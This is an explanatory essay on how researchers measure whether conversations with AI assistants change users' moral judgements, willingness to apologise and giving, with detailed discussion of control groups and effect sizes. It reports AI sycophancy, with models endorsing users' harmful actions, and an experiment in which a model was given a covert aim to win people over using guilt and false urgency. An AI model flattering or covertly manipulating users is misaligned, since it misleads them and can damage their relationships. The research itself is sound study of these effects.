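# Measuring how AI conversations change users' moral and prosocial dispositions

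## What is measured, and why the assistant's replies do not show it

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for personal advice as well as help with work. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations with the company's own assistant. It found that people asked what they personally should do in roughly 6% of them, and that 12% of those requests concerned relationships. Such advice may affect how people treat one another, so researchers in psychology and computer science have begun to study whether users, after a conversation, judge wrongdoing differently, apologise less, give more or treat others worse. They are studying how AI affects moral and prosocial dispositions. A disposition is a fairly stable tendency to judge or act in a certain way across situations, and prosocial means intended to benefit other people, as in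 helping, giving or mending a quarrel.

Suppose a user cancels on a friend's birthday dinner an hour beforehand to go to another party, and the friend takes it badly. That evening the user tells an assistant about the quarrel, and it replies that everyone has a right to put their own needs first. Does the conversation change what the user does next? The user might call the friend, send an apology, wait for the friend to give in, or cancel on someone else a month later.

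### Five things that can change

The user may come to a different *moral judgement*, which is an evaluation of one particular action, such as that cancelling was fine or that it was shabby. A rating of that action can measure the change, provided the researcher also knows what the rating would have been without the conversation. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as apologising first. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* explains that attitudes, unlike values, attach to specific actions or situations. Questions about an attitude therefore have to name the action or situation, and several questions measure it more reliably than one.

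*Understanding the intention-behavior gap* defines an *intention* as an instruction people give themselves to act, such as "I will ring her tomorrow." The evidence for an intention is the person's own statement. An intention to apologise or otherwise mend a conflict is a repair intention. Measuring an *act* requires a record of something done, such as a message sent or money given up, and measuring a *disposition* requires many such observations across occasions and situations.

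Studies often conflate these levels. Sinclair and colleagues titled their online study of nearly 8,000 people "Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change". Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) objected in *Expressing intentions is not climate action* that the study had measured intentions but no actual behaviour. Research on AI advice can measure the levels separately. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked participants how far they were in the right and, separately, how willing they were to make amends. They also analysed letters to the other person as a third measure.

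A changed disposition is the hardest of the five to establish. Latent state-trait theory, a branch of the psychology of measurement, treats every score as a sum. In the notation of *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, slightly shortened:

Y_t = ξ_t + ζ_t + ε_t

Y_t, the score on occasion t, is the sum of three terms. The first, ξ (xi), is the person's stable disposition. The second, ζ (zeta), is the effect of the occasion, such as tiredness, mood or a conversation that ended a minute ago. The third, ε (epsilon), is measurement error. A single rating after one chat gives only the sum. If users who talked to the assistant score a point lower on willingness to apologise, the whole difference could be in ζ and disappear by the next morning. To separate the terms, researchers must measure the same people repeatedly.

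In personality research, a person's state at a single moment is only loosely related to the corresponding trait. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* cites a correlation of .21 between one report of a person's momentary extraversion and their trait extraversion, so the two share about 4% of their variance. The psychologist Seymour Epstein's remedy was to average over many occasions, as *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* recounts. For the quarrel, that would mean finding the user slower to apologise to the friend this week, to a colleague next month and to a sister after that, each time compared with similar people who never had the conversation.

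### Why grading the replies is not enough

Most tests of AI assistants are output evaluations, which grade the replies but don't measure their effect on people. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) built an unusually broad one in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Language models play teenage and adult users in six-turn conversations with ten different models, and another model judges the transcripts against 809 criteria. Some of these are relevant to the quarrel, such as whether the model takes sides or encourages social isolation. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for that. All the users were simulated, so the benchmark could not measure changes in anyone's conduct. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of supporting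 users' agency does not show that a model makes any user more autonomous.

An assistant's replies do not show the downstream effect, meaning a change in the user's attitudes or behaviour that the conversation causes, because the same reply can affect users differently. Suppose an assistant tells three users that everyone has a right to put their own needs first. One drops the apology they were about to send to a friend. Another had already decided to apologise and does so. The third finds the flattery embarrassing, begins to see the friend's side and rings them at once. Cheng and colleagues found that identical replies had a stronger effect on readers who thought the adviser was objective.

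Experiments that measured both a model's replies and their effect on people have found that a change in the replies need not change the effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave a model the covert aim of winning participants over, and in one condition also told it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In conversations about public policy, this instruction raised the share of replies containing such a cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than static information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but this is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly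 when a participant was already resisting.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a study of giving. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI advisers affirmed the user's actions in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The model's answers when questioned alone would also have been a poor guide to the advice it gave. Asked directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 trials, but when it suggested a sum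 to a real person, the average was £36.70, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. The experiment does not rule out a modest fall in giving. Maier and colleagues calculated that the data comparing AI advice with no advice were only about 2.4 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one.

Users also choose what to ask and how to describe it. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 2,400 requests for romantic advice to two models. Phrasing a request as a question, a statement or a command made no systematic difference to the replies, while wording that presupposed the user was right had more influence. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models 1,000 quarrels, each told once from each party's side, and counted how often a model judged both parties not at fault. The rate also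 depended on how the model was accessed. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 43% of pairs through its consumer interface and in 82.3% through its developer interface.

Even as descriptions of replies, the grades are hard to compare. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not this is warranted. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers on it and points to two benchmarks that rank Google's Gemini differently. One counts giving way on facts as sycophancy and ranks Gemini the most sycophantic model, while the other counts protecting the user's self-image and ranks it the least. Output evaluation is still cheap, and developers can run it before release, so it is a good way to choose which replies to test on people.

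### What the person would have done otherwise

Transcripts of real conversations include real users but don't show how the conversation changed them. Anthropic could see that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and that, across all topics, sycophantic replies were twice as common when users pushed back (18% against 9%). It could not see whether Claude changed anyone's mind, because that requires knowing what the same person would have done without the conversation. Let Y(1) be a user's willingness to apologise after the chat, and Y(0) their willingness if the chat had not happened. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), and no one can observe both values.

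Surveying users before and after a conversation does not isolate its effect, because anger fades over an evening whether or not they open an app. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied people who used personalised models over time and attributed several of the changes to repeated exposure rather than to the personalisation they were testing. Comparing heavy users with light ones does not isolate the effect either, because people may use a chatbot more when they are already doing worse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse.

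Randomly assigning who discusses the quarrel solves the problem for groups. The two groups differ before the conversations only by chance, so the group that did not discuss the quarrel can be used to estimate the missing Y(0). The table shows twenty invented people who have just fallen out with a friend. Ten discuss the quarrel with a flattering assistant and ten discuss a holiday.

| Conversation | Willingness to apologise, from 1 to 7 | Mean | Standard deviation | Apologised within a week |
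|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarrel | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3 of 10 |
| A holiday | 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5 of 10 |

The average effect on willingness is the difference between the group means, 4.0 − 5.0 = −1.0 point. For the act itself, the difference is 30% − 50%, a fall of 20 percentage points. This is also a relative fall of 40%, because 30 is 40% less than 50. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference in means by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The result is Cohen's d, here −1.0 / 2.0 = −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever the sign. Because d depends on the spread as well as the difference in means, the same one-point drop in a group with a standard deviation of 1 would give a d of −1. The size of an effect on intention also does not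 carry over to behaviour. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* cites a review of 47 experiments, which found that medium-to-large changes in intention brought only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

Twenty people are too few to establish the direction of the effect. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from −2.9 to +0.9, so the assistant might have made people readier to apologise. With 200 people in each group and the same means and spread, the interval would run from −1.4 to −0.6.

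An average also doesn't show how individual users changed. The mean effect is −1 if every user drops by one point, but also if half drop by three and half rise by one. In the donation study, a handful of participants changed their planned gift by more than £50 after talking to an adviser, including one who raised it by £72. The study can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway, because the group without advice did not state a first preference.

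Even in a randomised study, researchers can pick the result they like. Someone who measures five unrelated outcomes, none of which the assistant affects, has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, the researchers file a dated plan that names the main outcome, the analysis and the grounds for excluding people, so readers can tell planned tests from later ones. Maier and colleagues, for example, preregistered their comparison of donations and say they added the Bayesian calculation afterwards.

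### When a change is for the worse

A real drop in apologies in the large version of the study might be an improvement if the friend has been bullying the user for years. A conversation can also leave someone more honest or generous, but even generosity is not always good. A person behind with the rent may be right to keep the £97. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues concede that no single notion of human flourishing is universally accepted. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* asks researchers to specify which changes would count as adverse and why, alongside possible benefits.

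Researchers can use several standards to judge whether a user has changed for the better, and these standards can disagree. Klem and Peters relied on a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who behaved badly, which gives a clear verdict but reflects one community's norms. A researcher could instead ask whether the user, on calm reflection, endorses the change, or whether the user's friend is better off. In their work on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They hold that manipulating someone wrongs that person even if the attempt fails or the new belief does no damage. A single score for "better" or "worse" may also hide mixed effects. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) observes that one history of interaction can have lasting consequences that point in different directions. For example, the user might become franker with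 friends and slower to forgive them.

Researchers who want to turn the quarrel into a study therefore have to make several choices, each of which narrows what the result can mean. They choose the assistant, how it behaves, and what the comparison group does instead. An effect measured against a chat about holidays may disappear when measured against a talk with a sensible friend. They decide what to ask the user, and whether to wait for an apology or measure something easier to observe, such as a donation. They also decide whether to follow up after a month, when some participants will have stopped answering. The people they recruit, usually for pay, may not have a quarrel in mind until a researcher asks for one. And if the researchers suspect that the flattering assistant does damage, they have to decide how much damage to a participant's real friendship they may risk.

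## The model people talk to and what it is compared with

To test whether a flattering assistant makes people slower to apologise, researchers need an assistant that flatters reliably and something for the other participants to do instead. Cheng and colleagues had the comparison group talk to an assistant that told them they were in the wrong. Later studies using milder comparisons have found less reason for concern, at least about single conversations.

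### Building the assistant

The easiest way to change how a model behaves is a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user does not see. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave every participant the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but varied its system prompt. The prompt told the model to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other. Both versions had to stay polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it. Without that rule, one group might have been more willing to apologise simply because its assistant had recommended it.

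Other researchers can reuse a system prompt word for word, but a prompt does not erase what the model learned in training. Language models tend to affirm users even when not told to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two steps to produce a neutral assistant. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instruction about whose side to take, and a second call to a language model then removed any remaining validating language. For a challenging assistant, the study added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

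Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, so that the new behaviour no longer depends on a prompt. It can also have unwanted effects. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that making a model warmer can lead it to make more mistakes and agree more with users' wrong beliefs. To separate sycophancy from ordinary mistakes, the researchers asked the original and retrained models each question twice, once alone and once with a user's wrong belief added. Errors that a model makes both times cancel out, which leaves only those brought on by the user's belief. If users of a warmer model apologised less, an experimenter would not know whether the warmth, the agreement or the bad advice caused the change.

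Researchers can also use an unmodified commercial assistant. This is closest to ordinary use, but the company may change the product during the study, and outside researchers cannot change one feature while holding the rest constant. A compromise is to build an imitation and compare it with models on the market. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, wrote a prompt to mimic products such as ChatGPT. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their imitation was about as sycophantic as the average of those models.

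Cheng and colleagues ran a similar check by giving the conversations from their live experiment to the public versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5. These models endorsed users' actions about as often as the affirming version did. But from the second turn onwards, the conversations already contained replies from the experimental models, which may have influenced how GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded.

A manipulation check tests whether the versions of the model differed in the way the researchers intended. Most teams have a language model grade the transcripts and then compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up in their tasks and recorded which ones the assistant raised. In the version that imitated a commercial product, 62% of the arguments raised supported the side the user already leaned toward.

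Such a check can also reveal unintended differences. Cheng and colleagues' affirming version mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the disapproving version did, and it brought up that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. The two groups therefore received different verdicts and also heard different amounts about the other person, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

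Participants can rate the assistant too. On the questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated bots built to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than bots built to be less so (d = 2.32). The difference was largest for uncritical agreement (2.17) and obsequiousness (1.85), but the sycophantic bots were also rated as somewhat more excited (0.46). An experimenter interested only in agreement would want to remove the difference in excitement. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for such ratings at the end of their longest study, which avoids drawing attention to flattery before participants have answered the main questions.

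People may notice that an assistant agrees with them and still not think it is biased. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues' participants considered the affirming and disapproving models equally objective. In written comments, 7% of those who had the affirming model called their model objective or unbiased, as did 8% of the rest.

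### The experiments by Cheng and colleagues

The research began with an audit of 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Cheng and colleagues gave them about 3,000 requests for personal advice that an advice columnist or a Reddit user had already answered. They added 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers judge quarrels, all by writers the forum had judged to be at fault. A third set contained more than 6,000 statements about harmful, deceitful or otherwise dubious actions. For the advice requests and the statements, the researchers used another language model to check whether each reply endorsed the user's actions. For the forum posts, they asked the models whether the writer was at fault.

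Across the advice requests and the forum posts, the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The 49% is best read as a gap in percentage points, because the human verdict sided with the writer in 0% of the forum posts and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those posts. On the advice requests, the individual models' endorsement rates average about 87%, compared with 39% for people.

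Two of Cheng and colleagues' decisions affect the size of this gap. They picked posts that the forum had condemned, so the human rate was zero and any random disagreement with the forum would count as siding with the user. They also counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. On the advice requests, this excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and about 68% of the human ones. When they measured explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, most models still endorsed users more often than people did, but two of the smaller models did so less often.

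Cheng and colleagues then measured the effect on users in three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In study 2a, 804 participants imagined themselves as the writer of one of four forum posts. One writer, for example, had announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. The forum had condemned all four writers, but GPT-4o's replies had cleared them. Participants read either GPT-4o's original reply, which affirmed the writer, or a disapproving version that GPT-4o had rewritten to follow the forum's argument. Half the participants read their reply in a chattier, friendlier tone.

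Participants then rated how far they were in the right, from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about apologising, making things better and changing something about themselves, which were averaged to measure repair intention. Readers of the affirming reply felt 2.04 points more in the right, and their repair intention was 1.45 points lower. The friendly tone made no difference to either result. Study 2b had the same basic form and found results in the same direction. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, telling readers that the reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect.

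Study 3 used real quarrels instead of imagined ones. Cheng and colleagues chose four situations in which a reasonable person could take either side, such as leaving someone out of a gathering or meddling in a friend's affairs, and looked for people who had been through something very similar. About half of the 1,713 people they recruited had no such quarrel to report, and 800 remained for the analysis. Each described the quarrel to the affirming or the disapproving version of GPT-4o in an eight-turn chat, then answered the same questions as before. Compared with those who talked to the disapproving version, those who talked to the affirming version felt 1.04 points more in the right, and their repair intention was 0.49 points lower.

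| Experiment | Outcome | Difference in points | Percentage change | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, imagined quarrel | Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +62% | 1.25 |
| 2a, imagined quarrel | Repair intention | −1.45 | −28% | −0.92 |
| 3, real quarrel | Feeling in the right | +1.04 | +25% | 0.64 |
| 3, real quarrel | Repair intention | −0.49 | −10% | −0.26 |

The values of d are calculated from the confidence intervals, assuming equal group sizes. By that measure, the effect on repair intention was less than a third as large for real quarrels as for imagined ones. People who lived through a quarrel know more about it than a forum post can convey, and they may have made up their minds long before the study. The real quarrels were also less one-sided than those in the forum posts. Because the two experiments differed in several ways, the results cannot show which difference made the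 effect smaller.

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after a disapproving reply and in 50% after an affirming one. This difference makes it less likely that the ratings only reflect how people use a seven-point scale, though writing a letter for a researcher doesn't commit anyone to sending it.

People nevertheless preferred the assistant that took their side. In study 3 they rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty.

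### Which group changed?

Return to the user who cancelled on a friend's birthday dinner. Suppose people in that position who talk to an affirming assistant average 4.2 on willingness to apologise, and those who talk to a disapproving one average 4.7. The gap is half a point, about the size Cheng and colleagues found in study 3. It may mean that affirmation made people less willing to apologise. It may equally mean that affirmation did nothing and being told off made the other group more willing. Write A for the mean after affirmation, D for the mean after disapproval and N for the mean in a third group that talks to a neutral assistant. Then:

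A − D = (A − N) + (N − D)

The experiment measures only the left-hand side. The table shows how the same half-point gap divides up under four invented values of N.

| Mean after a neutral chat (N) | Effect of affirmation (A − N) | Effect of disapproval (D − N) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4.45 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 4.2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

If baseline willingness to apologise is 4.7, the worry about flattery is fully justified. If it is 4.2, criticism makes people more willing to apologise and flattery has no effect. If it is 4.9, both assistants lower willingness, perhaps because people who feel accused hold to their position more firmly. Ratings taken before the chat would have helped a little in estimating the baseline, but participants in study 3 gave theirs only afterwards.

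A neutral conversation can also change people. An assistant that sets out both sides of a quarrel may remind the user how the friend felt. Suppose users average 4.2 after an affirming chat, 4.7 after a neutral one, and 4.2 after a chat about holidays. Affirmation then lowers the average by half a point compared with the neutral chat, but makes no difference compared with not discussing the quarrel at all. In the second comparison, the user has only missed the benefit of a balanced talk, and whether that counts as harm depends on what they would have done otherwise.

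Cheng and colleagues say they prompted the model to take a fixed side so that they had replicable control and could give every participant the same treatment. That justifies the two firm stances better than it justifies leaving out a group in between. Their check against GPT-4o and GPT-5 also helps defend the design, because if ordinary assistants already behave much like the affirming version, the experiment compares roughly what people use now with something stricter. But they instructed the stricter model to judge every user to be in the wrong, whatever the user had done, and few developers would want to release such a model.

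Two other research teams have included a middle group or a group with no conversation. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in conflict scenarios. They chose a neutral comparison to isolate the effect of affirming a user, because challenging a user may also have an effect. After a single conversation, the sycophantic model had not made people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less.

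This finding of no difference does not contradict study 3, because the two studies measured different outcomes and made different comparisons. Someone can blame a friend no more than before and still feel less need to apologise. The finding also does not rule out a small effect. If the study had two equal groups, it had about a 99% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.26, the size of the repair result in study 3. It had a slightly less than 60% chance of detecting half that effect, which is what would remain if affirmation and disapproval had contributed equally to the study 3 result. The finding is therefore evidence against a large effect of affirmation on blame after one chat. Affirmation could still have a modest effect on willingness to make amends, which someone could test by rerunning study 3 with a neutral group added.

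Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant, a more sycophantic one and no conversation. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, contributing to a common pot and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning before each decision, and the researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings. Talking to the ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, although the assistant mostly argued for whatever the user already favoured. Hardly any of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted this, and 82.3% expected the assistant to drive people further apart.

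The more sycophantic assistant, which was instructed to help users feel confident in their leaning, brought people together less than the other assistant did. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of no conversation. Comparison with the no-conversation group makes it clear that neither assistant polarised its users on average. Without that group, a researcher would have seen only that extra sycophancy left people further apart, and might have concluded that flattering assistants polarise their users. The results were the same for moral and non-moral decisions, though dividing three dollars with a stranger is very different from dealing with a falling-out with a friend.

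### Choosing a comparison

No comparison condition is right for every purpose. The choice depends on what the researcher, or whoever will use the result, wants to know.

| What the other group does | Question the researcher can then answer |
|---|---|
| Talks to a disapproving or challenging assistant | How far apart do two opposite designs leave people? |
| Talks to a neutral assistant | What does affirmation add to a balanced discussion? |
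| Talks to an ordinary commercial assistant | What would happen if the company made its product more flattering, or less? |
| Talks to an AI about something unrelated | What does discussing this subject with the assistant change, apart from the experience of chatting with an AI? |
| Talks to a person | What changes when people take a problem to an AI instead of to someone else? |
| Has no conversation | What is the total effect of the conversation, including the time spent thinking about the problem? |

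A chat about something unrelated is called an active control. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used one in experiments on political opinions. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, then discussed it with a sycophantic chatbot, a disagreeable one or one with no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable one made them less so. Chatbots without special instructions had no effect, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. If the same happens with quarrels, comparing a sycophantic assistant with a disagreeable one combines the effects of both and overstates the effect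 of flattery alone.

Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased but the disagreeable one as highly biased. They may have discounted what the disagreeable chatbot told them, in which case we could learn little from its effect about honest criticism from a source they trusted. This was less of a problem for Cheng and colleagues, whose participants found both models equally objective, probably because the disapproving model stayed polite and empathic. But the topics also differed, and people may be quicker to suspect bias in an argument about guns than in one about a party invitation.

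A comparison group that has no conversation also spends less time thinking about the issue. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that extra deliberation explained their result and found none, but thinking alone for three minutes about a friend's hurt feelings after a quarrel could have more effect than thinking about a savings plan. A researcher could check by adding a group that writes about the quarrel without an assistant.

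Each added group makes the estimates less precise unless the researcher recruits more people. In study 3, Cheng and colleagues had 400 people in each of two groups, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on repair intention extended about 0.27 points either side of the estimate. If they had split the same 800 people into four groups, it would have extended about 0.37 points, and they would probably have missed an effect of a quarter of a point. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 people for a three-week study with four groups: a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI.

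Whether users prefer a flattering model depends on the alternatives. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a model that approved of them to one that condemned them, which is not surprising. After short chats with three assistants, 54.6% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together, these results suggest that people like roughly as much agreement as commercial assistants already supply, and do not want much more.

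### Which humans?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in Cheng and colleagues' audit in a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, published in July 2026. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect on users, but argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to how people respond to one another in real life, where they are also likely to flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). For example, a close friend who hears about the birthday quarrel may well say that the other person overreacted.

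Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. People may want an adviser, an editor, an assistant or a neutral outside opinion, often several of these from the same system, so any single human baseline will be imperfect. The researchers had chosen strangers with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as neutral and objective. A second baseline, the judgements of paid online workers, gave similar results. They left open whether friends and relatives would resemble the models more closely or less.

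The reply is reasonable within limits, and Maier and colleagues' donation study offers some further support. In that study, human advisers talked live with a stranger but affirmed that person's actions far less often than the AI did, so live conversation alone does not make strangers as affirming as an assistant. Friends might be as affirming, though, and many users would otherwise have taken the quarrel to a friend.

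Meng's objection has little bearing on the gap between groups in studies 2a, 2b and 3, because those experiments compared two sets of AI replies, and that gap doesn't depend on how often people flatter. But how often people flatter does affect whether the gap matches any choice users face. If users would otherwise talk to an affirming friend, talking to an affirming assistant instead may change nothing. An experiment could test this by sending some participants to the assistant and others to the friend they would normally have called.

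### Percentages on a rating scale

News reports usually gave the effects as percentages, saying for example that people felt 25% more in the right after the live chat. The difference was 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7, so the comparison group's mean must have been about 4.16 (1.04 / 4.16 = 0.25). But the percentage depends on how the scale is numbered, which is arbitrary. If the researchers had numbered the same seven boxes from 0 to 6, the same answers would still have differed by 1.04 points, but the comparison mean would have been 3.16 and the increase 33%. If they had numbered the boxes from −3 to +3, the comparison mean would have been 0.16 and the increase 650%.

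Reversing the question also changes the percentage. If participants had rated how wrong they were, the comparison mean would have been 8 − 4.16 = 3.84, and the same answers would have produced a 27% fall.

Percentages also distort comparisons between experiments. The effect on feeling in the right was about twice as large in study 2a as in study 3 when measured in points (2.04 against 1.04), but two and a half times as large in percentages (62% against 25%), because the comparison group in study 2a had a lower mean, about 3.3. Within study 3, Cheng and colleagues measured trust from 0 to 7 and likelihood of returning from 1 to 7, so the 8% increase in trust in the model's competence and the 13% increase in likelihood of returning are not directly comparable.

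Reporting the difference in points, along with the scale's range and the standard deviation, avoids these problems. The rise of 1.04 points is about a sixth of the scale's range, and d is 0.64, however the researchers number the boxes. Percentages do make sense for the letters, because a count has a real zero. A fall from 75% to 50% means that a third of the expected apologies or admissions of fault were missing.

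## Asking people about their moral judgements

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, every participant judged a different quarrel. Psychologists who study moral judgement usually give everyone the same cases or statements, which makes the answers easier to compare. Researchers have given such tests to people who had just received AI advice, and found that a five-minute chat, or even four sentences of text, can change the answers. But people also change their answers when nobody has tried to persuade them, and sometimes they give the answer they think the researchers want.

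### What the questions capture

In the simplest measure, participants read a sentence about someone's behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rate how immoral it is from 1 to 9. The rating shows how they judge one action, usually a stranger's. Someone who gives a 7 to cancelling on a friend's birthday dinner may still excuse themselves for doing it.

In a sacrificial dilemma, participants decide whether to cause one death to prevent several. The best-known example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. The answers show how someone weighs the number of lives saved (the main concern in utilitarian ethics) against duties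 and rights (the main concern in deontological ethics). They reveal little about how that person treats friends. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) therefore used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, such as whether to skip a birthday party for a concert by a favourite band.

Some questionnaires use general statements instead of particular cases. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with short statements, and their answers give scores for five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These scores come closer to measuring a disposition than a rating of one event does, but a person can value loyalty in general and still let a friend down.

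Researchers measure how stable such answers are by asking the same people the same questions twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first scores did not help predict the second. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) collects earlier results and adds a study in which 288 people rated six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart.

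| Instrument | Retest correlation |
|---|---|
| Six sacrificial dilemmas, rated from 1 to 7 | .66 on average |
| Five sacrificial dilemmas, answered yes or no and averaged | .66 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, first study | .68 to .82, depending on the concern |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, second study | .46 to .75 |
| Older tests of how maturely people reason about moral problems | .44 to .72 |

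By convention, psychologists consider a correlation above .70 adequate. On the footbridge dilemma, 48% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants gave a different rating the second time, and 10% moved from one side of the scale to the other. On another dilemma, these figures were 56% and 20%. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds for good reasons. He also found that responses to dilemmas were about as stable as responses to two general questionnaires.

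Answers with a high retest correlation can still be easy to influence. If a conversation lowered everyone's rating by exactly one point, the correlation between the first and second ratings would be 1. The retest correlation measures how much individual answers move without any influence. With a correlation of .7 and normally distributed scores, about one person in five will move by a standard deviation or more between two sittings. In a randomised experiment, this movement makes the estimate less precise but affects both groups alike. In a study without a proper comparison, it can be mistaken for an effect of the conversation.

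A single conversation could most easily change how someone rates the event it was about. It would be more surprising, and more worrying, if a chat about one cancelled dinner lowered someone's loyalty score on a general questionnaire. A researcher could also look for an intermediate effect by asking about similar events the chat didn't cover, such as standing up a colleague. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, recommends repeating advice across several dilemmas to find out whether people eventually adopt the adviser's moral outlook.

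### Advice about trolleys and laptops

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report an early experiment on AI moral advice, run on 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They first asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its answers were sometimes for and sometimes against, and the researchers kept three of each. They then gave each of 1,851 people in the United States one of two trolley dilemmas and one of the six answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

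People were more willing to sacrifice one life after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the footbridge dilemma, the advice even changed which answer the majority gave. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

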